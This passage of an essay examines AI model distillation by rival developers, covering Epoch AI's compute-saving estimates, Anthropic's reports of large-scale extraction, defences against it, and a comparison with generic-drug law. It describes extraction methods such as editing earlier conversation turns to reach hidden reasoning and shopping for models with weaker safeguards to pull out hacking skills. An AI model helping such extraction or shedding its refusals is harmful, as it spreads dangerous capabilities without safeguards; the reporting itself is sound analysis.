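Epoch AI tried to estimate from such results how much computing distillation saves. The students needed several times less computing for their initial training than undistilled models with the same scores on GPQA, and orders of magnitude less on MATH. Epoch AI distrusts the larger figure because the two differ so much, so it also looked at models that keep up with others across many tests. OLMo 3 was trained partly through distillation, so Epoch AI takes its sixfold saving in training tokens as an upper limit on distillation's contribution. OpenAI's small "mini" models probably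 have several times fewer parameters than their teachers and do only slightly worse on many tests. People comparing answers side by side preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time.

From this patchy evidence, Epoch AI guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold gap in computing several-fold without closing it. If "several" means four, the gap shrinks to 2.5-fold. At the 6.8-fold yearly rate of progress implied by Woodward and Rogoyski's figures, a follower would then be a little under six months behind the leader instead of 14. Open-weight models have trailed by about two to six months at release, so distillation could explain much of why they have done better than expected from their budgets.

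### Doing well on tests and doing well at work

Epoch AI also warns that developers may tune distilled models, perhaps unintentionally, to particular benchmarks. OpenAI's mini models, for example, often do worse than their teachers at tasks that require recalling facts. The R1 results raise the same concern, since someone who tested the 7-billion-parameter student only on MATH would conclude that it was almost as good as R1.

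Lambert doubts that distillation is crucial even to the companies Anthropic named in February. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect on its next model. The exchanges attributed to Moonshot and MiniMax might have contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, enough to meaningfully improve the later stages of training. OLMo 3 used 20 billion tokens for part of those stages. But researchers have often found that training on a particular teacher's answers makes the student worse, for reasons that are hard to predict, so companies have to experiment to find out which answers to use and how to mix them with other data.

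Lambert wrote this before Anthropic published its September figures. At Lambert's rough figure of 10,000 tokens an exchange, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain about 1.5 trillion tokens, more than a quarter of the general text used to train OLMo 3. Not all of it would have been training data, because Anthropic says Alibaba also used Claude to develop its software and experiments. Still, the scale makes it harder to dismiss distillation as a minor supplement.

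Distillation copies a model's skills much more reliably than its safeguards. Anthropic reports from its own experiments that a distilled model can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects, because better general reasoning improves nearly all of a model's abilities. But Claude's refusals to help with dangerous requests don't carry over. Anthropic gives no figures for these experiments, so outsiders can't tell how large the effect is.

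### Refusing to sell to copiers

Some brand-name drug makers have also tried to stop copiers at the first step, by refusing to sell generic companies the tablets they need for comparison tests. A few could use safety restrictions as an excuse. Thalomid, Celgene's version of thalidomide, can cause severe birth defects, so the FDA allowed its sale only under strict controls. The generics company Mylan sued Celgene in 2014, alleging that it had used those controls to withhold samples of Thalomid and a related cancer drug, Revlimid.

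In December 2019, Congress passed the CREATES Act, which lets a generic or biosimilar developer sue a company that won't sell it enough of the original drug on commercially reasonable terms. The court can order the sale, award legal fees, and add a penalty of up to the company's revenue from the drug during the delay.

AI developers refuse customers in some regions, ban accounts that look suspicious, and require proof of identity. They also hide the reasoning that copiers most want. Claude now gives users a summary of its reasoning. Since Fable 5.1, Anthropic has also stopped new accounts on its developer service from editing earlier parts of a conversation, a common way to get at the hidden text. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also begun working together against distillation, according to InternetUA.

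These measures seem to have had some effect. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates from early evidence that they have cut the data distillers harvest from Claude by 90% to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that distillers get 10 to 100 times less hidden reasoning than before. Anthropic can count only the distillers it detects, so the true reduction may be smaller. Some distillers also switch to other models. Anthropic says Z.ai gave up trying to extract hacking skills from Fable and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because it judged their safeguards weaker.

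In November, The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) blamed these defences and new American limits on using overseas data centres for delays to new Chinese models, including Z.ai's GLM-5.5. Because the defences and limits came close together, the delays don't show how much distillation alone had helped. Computing may matter more, since Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases but expects to need 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

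The American government has sided with the original developers of AI models. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to detect distillers and to subtly alter the answers they send them, so that the copies turn out worse. A brand-name drug company that did the same, by sending altered tablets to a generic maker, would be sabotaging a safety study.

So far, though, this support has been more advice and chip controls than law against copying. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that by October the government had not put any company on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, over distillation. DSHR's Blog argues that copyright doesn't cover a model and that breaking a service's terms of use gives its owner only a weak claim in court. AI companies are also badly placed to complain that others collect their output, since they trained their own models on other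 people's web pages.

There are reasons for the law to treat the two industries differently. A drug company gets years of patent protection and exclusivity before it has to help its competitors, and an AI developer gets neither. A company that copies a drug also needs a regulator's approval before selling it, while a distiller can publish its model the day it is finished.

Celgene and Anthropic both gave safety as a reason for refusing to sell. Under the CREATES Act, the FDA decides whether a copier can handle a dangerous drug safely, and if it approves, the brand-name company can't cite the danger as a reason to refuse. No agency makes that decision for distillers, so Anthropic decides who is safe to sell to, although some of the buyers it turns away are its competitors.
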